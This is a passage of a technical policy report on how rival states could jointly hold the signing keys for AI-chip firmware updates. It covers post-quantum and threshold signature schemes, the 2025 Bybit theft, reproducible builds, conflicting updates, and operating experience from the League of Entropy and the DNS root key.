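But the panel expects others to improve the attack soon, and Anthropic says the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The panel advises organizations to keep moving to post-quantum schemes, use the highest security level they can, and combine schemes based on different mathematics. For a key that must last as long as a chip, this advice favours LMS, or a combination of LMS and ML-DSA, over ML-DSA alone.

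Faulty software may be a more immediate danger. *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (2026) includes a case study of failures in software for Dilithium, the scheme that became ML-DSA. As a possible safeguard, it discusses signing each message with both an elliptic-curve scheme and a post-quantum one and having the verifier check both.

### Separate keys and double signatures

States can get joint post-quantum control without waiting for a threshold scheme. Each state can create its own LMS or ML-DSA key, and the chip can require valid signatures from three of five listed keys. This needs no dealer, and each state can keep its key inside its own module, as SP 800-208 requires. With 32,768 one-time keys, an LMS signature is about 1.6 kilobytes, so three total less than 5 kilobytes.

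Mistakes are also less serious with separate keys. If one state reuses a one-time key, an attacker may be able to forge that state's signature but still needs two others. In Haystack, reusing a one-time key could let an attacker forge the complete signature.

Another option is to pair a classical threshold signature with a post-quantum signature and have the chip require both. How well this works depends on who holds the post-quantum key. The table shows what an attacker would need to forge an update under a 3-of-5 rule.

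| Signatures the chip requires | Today | With a large quantum computer | If someone breaks ML-DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FROST alone | 3 shares | The public key | 3 shares |
| FROST and the manufacturer's ML-DSA signature | 3 shares and the manufacturer's key | The manufacturer's key | 3 shares |
| FROST and three states' ML-DSA signatures | 3 shares and 3 ML-DSA keys | 3 ML-DSA keys | 3 shares |
| Three states' ML-DSA signatures | 3 keys | 3 keys | The public keys |
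| Three states' LMS signatures | 3 keys | 3 keys | 3 keys |
| Haystack | 3 shares, or the dealer's copy | 3 shares, or the dealer's copy | 3 shares, or the dealer's copy |

If the manufacturer holds the only post-quantum key, outsiders still can't forge an update once quantum computers arrive, but joint control ends. A government that had a quantum computer and could compel the manufacturer to sign would control every chip. Until quantum computers arrive, the manufacturer could veto any update. This arrangement is useful only as a temporary measure that the states would have to replace before anyone could break the classical key.

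Pairing a FROST signature with ML-DSA signatures from three states keeps joint control even if one of the schemes is broken. The chip must reject the update unless both parts are valid, because if it accepted either one alone, an attacker would only have to break the weaker scheme. The two parts can be separate signatures on the same file. Encryption Consulting describes this as the practical method today, since a format that combines both kinds into one signature is still a draft.

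However, once a chip can count post-quantum signatures from a list, FROST adds little. Each state could sign with its own elliptic-curve key as well as its ML-DSA key, which gives the same protection without nonces to guard or shares to renew. The chips would also need an update whenever the members change, even with FROST's shared key, because their list of post-quantum keys has to change.

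## How does each holder know what it is signing?

A valid 3-of-5 signature proves that three holders approved a particular file, but not that they knew what it would do. If every holder sees the same false description of a malicious update, a protocol that works perfectly will still produce a valid signature on it.

Several approvers reduce the risk of error only if they don't all make the same mistake. Suppose each of five holders has a 20 per cent chance of missing a fault planted in an update. If they check independently, the chance that at least three of them miss it is about 6 per cent. If they all rely on one report that has a 20 per cent chance of missing the fault, the risk stays at 20 per cent, even under a 5-of-5 rule.

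### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves exploited this weakness to steal about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bybit kept a reserve of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a wallet controlled by a program on the blockchain. The program required signatures from at least three approvers, each with their own key. They proposed and approved transfers through Safe{Wallet}, a website run by another company.

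The Bybit attackers never touched the keys. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), they broke into a Safe{Wallet} developer's laptop on 4 February, after the developer downloaded what looked like a stock-trading simulator, and stole session tokens. These temporary credentials let them into the company's cloud account without a second login check. Elastic's *Bit ByBit* dates their entry into the account to 5 February. A public web archive shows altered code on the website by 19 February.

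Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what the code did.

1. It checked whether the user was about to sign for Bybit's wallet. For everyone else, the website worked normally.
2. It saved a copy of the transfer that the approver wanted to sign, then replaced it with a different transaction.
3. After the approver's device had signed the replacement, the code restored the original details and attached the new signature to them. The next approver therefore saw a routine transfer.

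On the night of 21 February, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, logged on to approve what seemed to be a routine transfer of ether between accounts. Half an hour later, his chief financial officer called to say that all of it was gone (Oman Observer, 2025). The thieves had taken 401,347 ether and other assets.

The approvers signed a transaction that looked like a transfer of zero tokens. It moved no ether, but it changed the stored address that determined which program the wallet ran. The approvers had in effect authorized a malicious firmware update, because the wallet then ran the attackers' program, which let them empty it.

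The signers had a last chance to notice on their signing devices. Rivas and colleagues don't know which models Bybit used, but some would have shown the transaction's fields and others only a string to sign blindly. Even the fields were hard to interpret. One contained a 1 where an ordinary transfer has a 0, but Bybit had legitimately signed a similar transaction in January. According to American Banker, Zhou said that this kind of transfer "shows a lot of code" instead of the destination, and that he hadn't fully checked it.

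The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking operation for the theft (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). The security firm Sygnia found the altered code in saved browser files and established that the attackers removed it from the website two minutes after the theft (Sikder, *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, 2025). Investigators found no direct break-in at Bybit.

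The Safe Ecosystem Foundation, which promotes the wallet, said that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in the wallet program or the website's source code. That may be too generous, because Rivas and colleagues infer that the company's server accepted a signature that did not match the transaction stored with it. They report that the server now checks that the two match. In August 2026, Bybit (2026) said it had recovered about $48.4 million, roughly 3 per cent of the loss.

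A threshold signature would not have helped. FROST requires every chosen holder to sign the same message, but the website could give each approver the same wrong message. A security researcher quoted by The Block saw a similar pattern in the 2024 thefts of $230 million from the exchange WazirX and $50 million from the lending platform Radiant.

### Compiling the update independently

A careful approver could have read the few fields of Bybit's transaction, but nobody can read a firmware file that way, because it consists of several million bytes of machine instructions compiled from source code. The holders have to examine the source code and then make sure that the file they sign was compiled from it.

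Reproducible builds let each holder check what it is signing. The manufacturer gives the holders the source code, the build instructions and the exact versions of the compiler and other tools. Each holder compiles the source on its own computer, hashes the resulting file, and signs only if the hash matches that of the file it has been asked to approve.

Ordinary builds often fail this test even when everyone is honest. Compilers may insert the time of the build or the name of the source folder, and may process files in whatever order the computer lists them. The manufacturer has to remove all such sources of variation. It must also add any signatures after the build, since the holders can't reproduce a signature made with someone else's private key.

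A machine should compare the hashes, because an official in a hurry may check only the first eight of a SHA-256 hash's 64 hexadecimal characters. An attacker who can vary a few unused bytes in a malicious file needs about 4 billion attempts to match those eight, which takes a graphics card seconds.

Independent builds catch tampering that happens after programmers have written the source. The Bybit attackers tampered at this stage by altering the file on the web server without changing the source. Rivas and colleagues note that making browsers accept only a known version of that file would have prevented the theft, provided the attackers could change nothing else.

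But a file built correctly from malicious source code is still malicious, so each holder needs people who can read the changes since the last version and recognize a deliberate weakness disguised as a mistake. All the holders also use the same compiler, because different compilers produce different files. If someone has planted a back door in that compiler, every holder will produce the same bad file, and the hashes will match.

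### CHAINIAC

In 2017 Kirill Nikitin and colleagues published CHAINIAC, a system that combines independent builds with joint signing. It places a group of independent servers, called witnesses, between a program's developers and its users.

1. The developers sign a release and send it to the witnesses.
2. The witnesses check that enough developers have signed. Some of the witnesses also compile the source and compare the result with the developers' file.
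3. If the checks succeed, the witnesses sign the release together and add it to a public log.
4. A user's computer accepts only releases that are in the log and have the joint signature.

The log also records changes to the signing keys. Its entries contain links that skip over many other entries, so a computer that has been offline for years can verify the latest release without going through every release it missed. This would be useful for a chip that has spent three years in a warehouse.

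The process took an average of five minutes per release in tests with packages from the Linux distribution Debian. In tests with data from PyPI, a repository of Python software, users got security comparable to checking every update themselves, with a fifth of the data. Five minutes is trivial for states that sign four updates a year, although a full firmware build may take longer. Experts would need far longer to read the source than the machines would need to build it.

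CHAINIAC used CoSi, one of the schemes that the overlapping-session attack breaks, but a new version could keep the rest of the design and use a safer scheme.

### When the manufacturer keeps its source secret

All this depends on access to the source code, which an accelerator company may not want rival states to see. Export-control law may also forbid the company from sharing it.

One compromise is a supervised review. Each state sends experts to the manufacturer's site to read the source and compile it there, and they take away only the hash. But a computer supplied by the manufacturer could display a false hash, and one supplied by the visitors could secretly copy the code. The visitors could instead bring several identical computers. The manufacturer would choose one for the build and keep it afterwards, and could take another apart to look for hidden transmitters.

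Starting in 2010, Britain used a dedicated centre to review the source code of telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that flaws in Huawei's build process still had to be fixed before the centre could show, on a large scale, that the code it had reviewed was the code in use. Access to source code therefore has limited value without reproducible builds.

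Another compromise is for one trusted body to review the code and report to the rest. This takes less work, but every holder then relies on the same description again.

A third approach is to reduce how much code the states must approve. Petrie and Aarne warn that auditors may find it hard to confirm what firmware on a proprietary chip does. They favour a design in which an open-source guarantee processor sits on the accelerator's data path, so it can check workloads without trusting the accelerator's internal operation. The states could then jointly sign only the open firmware and leave the proprietary firmware to the manufacturer. This works only if the proprietary firmware cannot bypass the guarantee processor.

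Open code doesn't remove all suspicion either. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, whose designs were public. They suggest that rival states review a design together and require a justification for every choice, which would make a hidden weakness harder to introduce.

### Two valid updates at once

Even holders who understand exactly what they are signing may not know what the others have signed.

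Suppose five states disagree about a limit on training runs, and two drafts of version 13 are in circulation. Holders 1 and 2 sign the strict draft after hearing that the other states have dropped the lenient one. Holders 3 and 4 hear the opposite and sign the lenient draft. Under a 3-of-5 rule, each draft needs one more signature. Holder 5 is dishonest and signs both, which makes both valid. A chip keeps whichever version it receives first, because its rollback counter then refuses a second file with the same number. Holder 5 can therefore send the strict version to everyone else and install the lenient one on its own chips.

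Two groups of k holders have 2k members between them, counting the overlap twice. Since there are only n holders, at least 2k − n of them must be in both groups. An honest holder signs only one of two conflicting updates, so if each group signs a different one, everyone in the overlap must be dishonest.

| Rule | Dishonest holders who can sign anything alone | Who can help sign two conflicting updates | Who can block every update |
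|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

No rule for five holders can withstand two dishonest ones in all three respects. That takes at least seven holders and a 5-of-7 rule.

A secret extension of the old rules can conflict with an update in the same way. If new rules need signatures from all five holders and an extension needs three, three holders would have to cheat by signing both.

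### Detecting or preventing a conflict

One of Aarne and Petrie's remedies is attestation, in which each chip reports what firmware it is running. The report should contain the firmware's hash as well as its version number, because both drafts in the example are version 13. Attestation covers only the chips that inspectors know about, so a state could claim that some chips were lost in transit and move them to a secret data centre. A state could also delay its own update until the others had installed theirs, and break the new rules in the meantime.

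They also suggest putting each approver's key in a tamper-resistant device that adds a serial number or time stamp to everything it signs. The device would keep a record of what it has signed and block any conflicting update or extension. They leave the details to further research. A threshold scheme adds some complications.

- **Failed drafts:** If a device has approved a draft of version 13 that never got enough signatures, it can't approve an amended version 13. The group has to use number 14. With BLS, someone could still complete the old draft later, so the device should also check that the two drafts' lifetimes don't overlap.
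- **Replaced devices:** A new device needs its predecessor's record as well as a share. A device restored from an old backup could otherwise sign a conflicting update.
- **Broken devices:** Under a 3-of-5 rule, a state that has defeated the protections on its own device can still play the part of holder 5.

Such devices could also help show that an update was never signed. Petrie and Aarne point out that this would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the private key. With a threshold key, evidence from n − k + 1 holders is enough, because the remaining k − 1 can't produce a signature. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three holders would have to account for every device that has a copy of their shares.

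A public log instead makes secret updates useless. The operator puts the hash of each signed update into a Merkle tree and signs the root. A chip accepts an update only if it comes with a proof that the tree includes it. With up to 1,024 updates in the log, the proof needs ten hashes, or 320 bytes. Chrome and other browsers use similar logs to expose fraudulent website certificates.

A log exposes a rival update only if someone watches it, and by then a chip may already have installed the update. A dishonest operator could also keep two logs, one for the public and one for the chips in a secret data centre, because isolated chips can't check their log against the public one. Several states could sign the log's root together to prevent this, but under a 3-of-5 rule one dishonest state could again help sign two different roots. The operator would also gain a veto, since it could refuse to log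 an update.

### Evidence of who signed

If an update were disputed, states would want to know who had approved it. Separate keys would show this, but a Schnorr or ECDSA threshold signature does not show which holders made it, so holder 5 could deny having signed either draft.

FROST holders can restore this evidence by keeping the signed requests and responses they would use to settle a failed session. Anyone can then confirm that the recorded responses add up to the signature the chip received.

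Each holder should sign its entries with a separate long-term key. Any k colluding holders could forge a response from a state that took no part, but they couldn't sign the record with that state's long-term key.

Three holders who collude on a secret update can hide their identities by keeping no record of the session. The chips would still accept their signature, and the other two holders could prove only that at least three shares, or a copy of the whole key, had been used. A log's operator could refuse any update that lacks a complete session record, and chips that require proof of logging would then reject that update. This depends on the operator enforcing the rule honestly.

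Some schemes put evidence of who signed into the signature. In 2022 Dan Boneh and Chelsea Komlo proposed TAPS, in which the public can't tell who signed but the owner of a secret tracing key can. States could split that key among themselves as well, so that no government could identify the signers alone. But an ordinary Schnorr verifier can't check a TAPS signature, so a manufacturer would have to build a new verifier into the chip.

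## How have organizations fared with jointly held keys?

The public record of jointly held keys comes from companies, universities and non-profit bodies, all of which want their system to work. Their experience shows how often key ceremonies fail and how groups lose members, but reveals less about how rivals would behave.

### The League of Entropy

The League of Entropy is a consortium that publishes random numbers for blockchains and other applications. Several organizations produce each number together, so users don't have to trust any one of them. League of Entropy (2020) lists the founding members as Cloudflare, Kudelski Security, Protocol Labs, the University of Chile and EPFL, a Swiss technical university. They started the consortium in 2019. Each member runs the same software, drand, on at least one server, or node. According to Cloudflare, a doctoral student at EPFL began writing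 drand in 2017.

The nodes hold shares of a BLS key, so they can sign without rounds of messages. The main network signs every 30 seconds and a second network every three seconds, for a total of 31,680 signatures a day. Each signature covers a round number that every node works out from its own clock. On the main network, it also covers the previous signature. The hash of the signature is the random number.

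These signatures can also serve as evidence of the time. The blockchain project *future drand* uses them to detect when a blockchain's clock is running late, because no signature for a round can exist before the League makes it. A chip could similarly use them to detect that its update had expired, but only if its owner allowed the signatures to reach it.

The League relaunched its main network in July 2020 with a new key, nine nodes and a threshold of five. drand (2020) records that key generation took 41 minutes and that Protocol Labs' public service had a planned outage of about a day during the changeover. The League could abandon its first key because applications could load a new one, but a chip with a single root key in its fuses cannot replace that key.

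The network had 18 nodes by early December 2020, then grew to 22 with a threshold of 12. Some members ran more than one node, including Protocol Labs with three, so the 12 nodes needed for a signature could belong to fewer than 12 organizations. Members vote on candidates every quarter, according to drand's *QRL joins The League of Entropy* (2021), and newcomers start on a test network. drand lists ZenGo, StorSwift, IPFSForce and Automata among those that joined later. The Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya joined in July 2025, according to Randamu (2025), which maintains the software.

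### Failed ceremonies

To admit a member, the League reshares its key. One node acts as leader and proposes a list of participants, and the nodes then run the resharing protocol. For years, the operators of every node had to be online at an agreed time to do this.

| Date | Ceremony | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2020 | New key, main network | Succeeded in 41 minutes |
| 29 July 2020 | Resharing, test network | Abandoned after about three hours |
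| 23 September 2020 | Resharing, main network | One new member could not join, despite three hours of attempts |
| 9 December 2020 | Resharing, main network | Abandoned within an hour because of a bug |
| 16 December 2020 | Repeat of the previous ceremony | Succeeded in 37 minutes |
| May 2023 | Resharing, test network | Two of 12 nodes did not finish |
| 21 February 2024 | Resharing, test network | Aborted after a series of bugs |

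Only two of drand's five ceremonies in 2020 fully succeeded. drand's *League of Entropy* (2020) gives no cause for the July failure, but its *Mainnet Q3/2020 onboarding ceremony* (2020) says some nodes had trouble receiving their shares in September. The main network kept producing random numbers during both of its failed ceremonies, and drand's *Mainnet resharing ceremony* (2020) confirms this for the one in December. A failed resharing is harmless as long as enough holders still have working old shares.

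The failure in February 2024 was more serious because the test network stopped for about 45 minutes. McClurg (2024), in *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February*, explains that the network had been losing nodes for months. Two of its 12 nodes had dropped out during the May 2023 resharing. A third failed to upgrade its software, and its operator stopped responding. Then a new employee at another member ran the wrong command and overwrote the key of that member's node, which also had connection problems. That left eight nodes, one more than the threshold of seven.

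If each node is available 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a 7-of-12 network has too few nodes to sign about once in 1,850 attempts. If only eight nodes remain and the threshold is still seven, it has too few nearly one time in five. A 3-of-5 group of states that lost two shares and did not restore them would face the same problem, because every signature would need all three remaining holders.

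The final cause was a software update that switched some nodes to unencrypted connections while others expected encrypted ones, so too few could communicate. The developers released a fix the same day and the network recovered.

The resharing then failed for other reasons. A node rejected the leader's signature on a message, and the leader aborted the ceremony without knowing whether the others had received the proposal. If they had, the resharing could have continued. Another bug then made the leader's node reject a new proposal, and the other nodes would have rejected it too. It was past midnight for some participants in Asia, and the group gave up.

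This was the second aborted ceremony in a row, and McClurg wrote that everyone was suffering from "ceremony fatigue". Version 2 of drand was designed to let members join a resharing at any time within a week. That would suit governments better, since each could choose when to open its vault. But governments could not copy the same-day repairs, because each would want to examine a patch before installing it on a machine that holds its share.

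The League of Entropy still reshares regularly. Its *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance*, part of a funding plan, provides for ceremonies every quarter in 2026.

### What happens to users

If too few nodes respond, the League cannot produce a signature, and applications that need the next random number must wait. Once enough nodes return, they work through the missed rounds. The main network appears to have avoided this since its relaunch. McClurg claimed 100 per cent uptime for it in 2024, and drand's status page showed the same figure for the 90 days to 28 February 2026. These are the operators' own measurements, and the page mainly tracks servers run by Protocol Labs.

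Users can also lose service because of a fault in their own systems. Filecoin, a data-storage network that depends on drand, had such a failure on 16 September 2024. Pingoru's *Filecoin incident* (2024) reports that many of its nodes could not verify drand's random numbers and fell out of step for two hours and 17 minutes. IsDown's *Outage in filecoin* (2024) reports that a patch to Filecoin's own software fixed the problem.

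The League depends heavily on shared software, and a high threshold offers little protection when one flaw affects every node. Its website, League of Entropy's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service*, describes the members as unrelated organizations that keep each other at "arm's length" for security. But in February 2025 a member at StorSwift reported a potentially very serious flaw in the software they all used, and the developers released a fix the next day. The flaw had been there since June 2024, according to McClurg (2025) in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*. The developers are confident that nobody exploited it on any major network, because an attack would have been immediately obvious.

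### The DNS root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates internet names into numeric addresses. Digital signatures let resolvers, the servers that look up names, detect forged answers. To check these signatures, resolvers rely on one root key, which the non-profit ICANN manages through its IANA department.

ICANN keeps complete copies of the DNS root key in hardware security modules at two sites in the United States. Each site has seven officers from outside ICANN, who live in various countries, and at least three must attend before a module can sign. They carry physical keys to the boxes containing the smart cards that activate it. The root key is not a threshold key, because the officers share access to it but do not hold pieces of it. Anyone who extracted it from a single module could sign without them.

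In a typical ceremony, the root key signs the working keys that ICANN's partner Verisign will use for the next three months. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists 62 numbered ceremonies up to August 2026, usually four a year. It also shows that IANA replaced 14 credential holders between May 2022 and November 2025. An officer who leaves can't keep a usable part of the key, because the smart cards stay at the site. Seven other people keep cards for restoring a backup, and IANA reissued those cards when it replaced two of these people in April 2024.

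IANA's key ceremonies can run late without affecting users. In 2026 IANA scheduled them seven to nine weeks before the working keys were due to take effect. When the lock on a safe failed in February 2020, the ceremony took place four days late, still more than six weeks before the keys were needed.

The pandemic was a bigger test because some officers could not travel to the April 2020 ceremony. They sent ICANN staff the keys to their boxes, and IANA signed working keys for three calendar quarters at once. It did so again in February 2021, so it needed no further ceremony until October. These measures kept the DNS running, but they gave one organization more of the access that the officers were supposed to control. States could similarly sign several extensions of a chip update in advance, but they would then be unable to withhold them later.

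IANA (2026) reports that 16 consecutive annual audits of the root key found no exceptions. That is a strong record for one operator following its own procedures, but rival states would still be reluctant to put the whole key in modules that one organization controls under one country's laws.

Relying on particular hardware has also caused trouble. IANA created a replacement root key in April 2023 but never put it into service because the modules that held it were reaching the end of their support (Wessels and Arends, 2026, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*). A year later, it created another key in new modules.

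### The key change of October 2026

ICANN has changed the root key twice. It postponed the first change from 2017 to 2018 because it feared that too many resolvers did not have the new key. The change caused problems for far fewer users than anyone had expected, according to ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover*.

For the second change, ICANN published the new key in January 2025, 21 months before it was to start signing. Many resolvers can adopt a new key automatically after it has appeared in the DNS, signed by the old key, for a set period (IANA, *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*). Others need a software update or a manual settings change. ICANN (2026) warned that resolvers without the new key might be unable to look up names.

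The new key began signing on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major disruption in the first days but described two isolated problems. An administrator reported that mail servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system could not look up signed domains, so emails went undelivered. A router owner found that the router's firmware recognized only the old key.

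Both problems affected devices that had missed the new key despite the long notice. An administrator can usually repair a resolver by adding the key or temporarily turning off signature checks. A chip's owner must not be able to do either, so a missed key change could leave the chip unusable. Domain Brief had also reported in August that nobody knew exactly which systems were ready. States could use attestation to check which known chips had the new key before retiring the old one.

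ICANN plans to revoke the old key in January 2027, create an ECDSA key that year, and retire RSA in 2029.

### The Internet Computer and Sigstore

The Internet Computer, a blockchain network that the DFINITY Foundation launched in 2021 to run applications, uses threshold signatures on a larger scale. The network divides its servers, called nodes, into groups called subnets. Many subnets have 13 nodes, and each subnet has its own threshold key. In a 13-node subnet, nine nodes must contribute to the signature that certifies a result. They sign automatically, about once a second or more often. When a node joins or leaves, the subnet reshares its key.

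People must approve new versions of the node software by voting with the network's tokens. The servers that hold the key shares then install the approved version automatically, so an operator who disagrees with the vote cannot veto the update by withholding a share, as a state could.

Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, uses separate keys rather than shares of one key, under the rules of The Update Framework. Five people from companies and universities each received a hardware token with their own key, and any three can approve a new root file, which lists the keys that users' software trusts. They held the first signing ceremony in June 2021, and that root file was valid for six months. States would need a similar kind of deliberate, infrequent approval, and the holders can sign at different times without threshold cryptography.

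### How comparable are these groups?

| Group | Members | Approval | Signing rate | Effect of a long delay | Source of the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Entropy | Cooperating organizations | Automatic | 31,680 a day | Applications wait for random numbers | Shared drand software |
| DNS root | One operator with outside officers | Scripted ceremony | About 4 ceremonies a year | Resolvers reject DNS answers | The operator |
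| Internet Computer | Independent server operators | Automatic, after a token vote on software | Tens of thousands a day per subnet | Applications on the subnet stop | DFINITY |
| Sigstore | Cooperating individuals | Deliberate | A few a year | The root file expires | The project |
| States approving chip updates | Rivals | Deliberate | About 4 a year | Chips lock | Not yet decided |

The League's long run of successful signatures is good evidence that separate organizations can keep a threshold key working. But its nodes sign a number that they all read from a clock, so no member has to study a proposal, and none would gain from a different number. This record therefore doesn't show whether governments can agree on the text of an update.

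The League's resharing ceremonies are a closer comparison because they happen about as often as chip updates would, require people in different countries to act, and need everyone to accept the same proposal. They have failed much more often than signing has, even though the published reports contain no accusation that a member deliberately caused trouble. If states held the key shares, one of them could disrupt a ceremony on purpose and make it look like an ordinary fault.

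Like the League, states could practise first, using a test key and a few test chips. They would find many of the software faults and learn how much time each government needs to take part. They would learn less about deliberate stalling, because states have little reason to block a test update.

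## Which schemes are standardized?

NIST has not approved any threshold signature scheme, although several schemes produce signatures that pass its standard checks. A government that wants to buy or run signing machines needs to know whether the scheme has a published specification, whether the algorithm is officially approved, and whether anyone has validated the product.

### Specified, approved and validated

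A specification, which anyone can publish, describes a protocol in enough detail for separate developers to build machines that work together. An approved algorithm is one that a government allows its agencies to use for a particular purpose. A validated module is a particular version of a product that an accredited laboratory has tested and that NIST and its Canadian counterpart have certified. American federal agencies must generally use validated modules when they protect sensitive information with cryptography.

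NIST's standard for Ed25519 requires the signer to derive the nonce from a secret and the message, while holders of FROST key shares on the same curve choose their nonces at random. A chip can't distinguish the two kinds of signature, so Brandão and Peralta call them interchangeable. The chip could therefore run an approved verifier inside a validated module while the states' signing machines ran a procedure that no NIST standard describes.

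Validating those machines would also require new tests. A laboratory can give an ordinary signing module a key and a message and check the resulting signature. A FROST machine returns only a response, and the correct value depends on what the other holders sent. Many of the failures described earlier occurred only when another holder cheated, so the laboratory would have to simulate dishonest holders as well as honest ones.

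### What RFC 9591 covers

The FROST specification, RFC 9591, appeared in June 2024. Internet standards are also RFCs, but this one is informational and is not a candidate for any level of internet standard. It comes from the Internet Research Task Force, not the IETF, and Connolly and colleagues present it as the consensus of a research group.

It defines five ciphersuites, each of which combines a group with a hash function.

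| Group | Hash function | Signature size | Compatible verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | SHA-512 | 64 bytes | Ordinary Ed25519 |
| Ed448 | SHAKE256 | 114 bytes | Ordinary Ed448, with an empty context string |
| ristretto255 | SHA-512 | 64 bytes | One written for this ciphersuite |
| P-256 | SHA-256 | 65 bytes | One written for this ciphersuite |
| secp256k1 | SHA-256 | 65 bytes | One written for this ciphersuite |

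Connolly and colleagues recommend ristretto255, which is built on the same curve as Ed25519 but spares developers some checks. A chip designer would probably prefer Ed25519 because its verifier already exists and has NIST's approval. P-256 is a NIST curve, but NIST has no standard for Schnorr signatures on it. Bitcoin uses secp256k1, but its Schnorr scheme hashes inputs differently from FROST, so a Bitcoin verifier would reject FROST signatures.

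The specification leaves key generation out of scope, apart from an appendix on using a trusted dealer. It doesn't make signing robust, and refers readers to ROAST for that. It has no procedure for refreshing or resharing a key, and it assumes the holders have already agreed on which algorithms to use. States would have to find a separate protocol for each of these tasks. ChillDKG could create the key, but it is written for Bitcoin's curve, so a group that chose Ed25519 would have to adapt it.

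### NIST's route to a call

NIST's first report on threshold schemes, IR 8214, was published in March 2019 and covered the difficulties of standardizing and validating them. A bulletin titled *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* followed the next month. NIST published a roadmap in 2020, and its 2022 notes on threshold EdDSA and Schnorr signatures are still a draft. After two drafts of a public call, it issued the final version, IR 8214C, on 20 January 2026.

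The NIST Threshold Call asks for reference material. In *MPTS 2026 and the NIST Threshold Call*, Brandão (2026) describes the process as "not a competition for selection of a standard". NIST will post the submissions it accepts, invite public analysis, and then write a report that may recommend further work. Acceptance means only that a submission met the conditions for posting.

The call has two classes. Class N covers threshold versions of algorithms that NIST already specifies, and their signatures must pass the ordinary verifier. Class S covers algorithms outside NIST's standards that offer some advantage, such as being easier to share among holders. A chip would usually need a new verifier for Class S schemes.

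Every submission must include a version with about 128 bits of security against ordinary computers. A scheme that claims quantum resistance must be at least as hard to break as the AES-128 cipher. Some protocols have a small chance of failing regardless of the attacker's computing power, which must be no more than about one in a trillion per run. Teams must prove that their schemes withstand key-share holders who break the protocol's rules. Under the final call, they can give a reasoned argument instead of a proof for attackers who choose which holders to corrupt while the protocol is running.

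A scheme could meet all these requirements and still let one holder block every signature, because the call allows teams to treat availability as non-critical. The call also accepts protocols that produce quantum-resistant signatures but use quantum-vulnerable cryptography between the holders. If that cryptography hides the shares, someone who recorded the messages could one day recover the key, so states should require quantum resistance in the protocol as well as in the signature.

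### A timetable that keeps moving

Each team must first submit a short preview and give a talk. It can then submit a full package, which the public will analyse.

Before NIST finalized its call, Regenscheid (2025) announced in *MPTS Workshop and Preview Writeups* that a lapse in government funding had delayed the first previews until 2026. The final call set deadlines of 22 June for the third round of previews and 19 October for complete packages. NIST later moved the June deadline to 7 August, and the talks ran until 13 October. NIST said it would confirm the package deadlines only after those talks, but on 20 November its page still listed no dates. Its analysis report, expected in about 2027 according to the call, may therefore also be late.

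### Sixty previews

The three rounds drew 26, 10 and 24 preview writeups. Forty of the 60 cover signing, and the rest cover encryption, key generation and supporting tools. The counts below combine NIST's list with Brandão's breakdown of the first round. Some teams appear in more than one row.

| Signature produced | Teams | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| EdDSA or another Schnorr signature | 8 | FROST, FaFROST, Teddy |
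| ECDSA | 10 | DKLs, KU, Trout++ |
| RSA | 1 | SplitKey |
| ML-DSA | 4 | Mithril, Quorus, TALUS, SplitKey |
| Hash-based | 2 | Haystack, TALH |
| Falcon, which NIST has chosen for a future standard | 1 | ATMACA |
| Signatures outside NIST's standards | 16 | tBLS, Hermine, Kettle |

SplitKey, the fourth ML-DSA candidate, is server-assisted, so it may not suit a group of equal states. Teddy is a threshold scheme for deterministic EdDSA, so it is closer to NIST's standard than FROST, which uses random nonces.

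Some of the previews address problems from earlier sections. According to NIST's *TCPT2* (2026), the programme of the second round, Trout++ can run inside ROAST, unlike any threshold ECDSA scheme that Ruffing knew of in 2022. A team from Dfns proposes only a way to deliver messages. In its design, the coordinator can block a session but can't otherwise harm it, and the holders agree on the list of participants in one round.

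States shouldn't treat a place on the list as a recommendation. In the same programme, the TALUS team presented its threshold ML-DSA scheme in July, then changed its slides in September to address an attack that could recover the key from an earlier version of the scheme.

In thirteen of the writeups, the teams declared that patents or pending patents may apply (six in the first round, three in the second and four in the third). Eight of the thirteen cover signing. The FROST team declared none. But the call's disclosure request covers only patents linked to a team's own members, employers or sponsors, so a blank entry doesn't rule out a claim by someone else.

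### China's algorithms

Even a NIST standard for threshold signatures would settle which scheme to use for only some governments. China, Russia and South Korea have their own signature algorithms. China's is SM2, which its cryptography authority published in 2010. SM2 uses a 256-bit elliptic curve and is normally used with a Chinese hash function, SM3. SM2 has since become a Chinese national standard and part of an international one.

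China's Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, covers commercial cryptography such as SM2. Operators of critical infrastructure must use commercial cryptography where other laws or state rules require it, and must have its security assessed. Separate rules govern cryptography for state secrets. If the Chinese government classified its share of a chip-signing key as a state secret, those rules might determine which machines could hold it.

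A quantum computer would break SM2 as easily as ECDSA. In February 2025 a Chinese standards institute invited researchers worldwide to propose quantum-resistant algorithms. This programme is separate from NIST's, so China may choose a signature scheme other than ML-DSA.

No SM2 scheme is on NIST's list, although Class S could include one. Chinese researchers do take part in the process. For example, Yingjie Lyu of Shandong University presented Twig.

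### Sharing an SM2 key

Chinese cryptographers have published both two-party and larger threshold versions of SM2. Its signing equation is

s = (k − r·d)/(1 + d).

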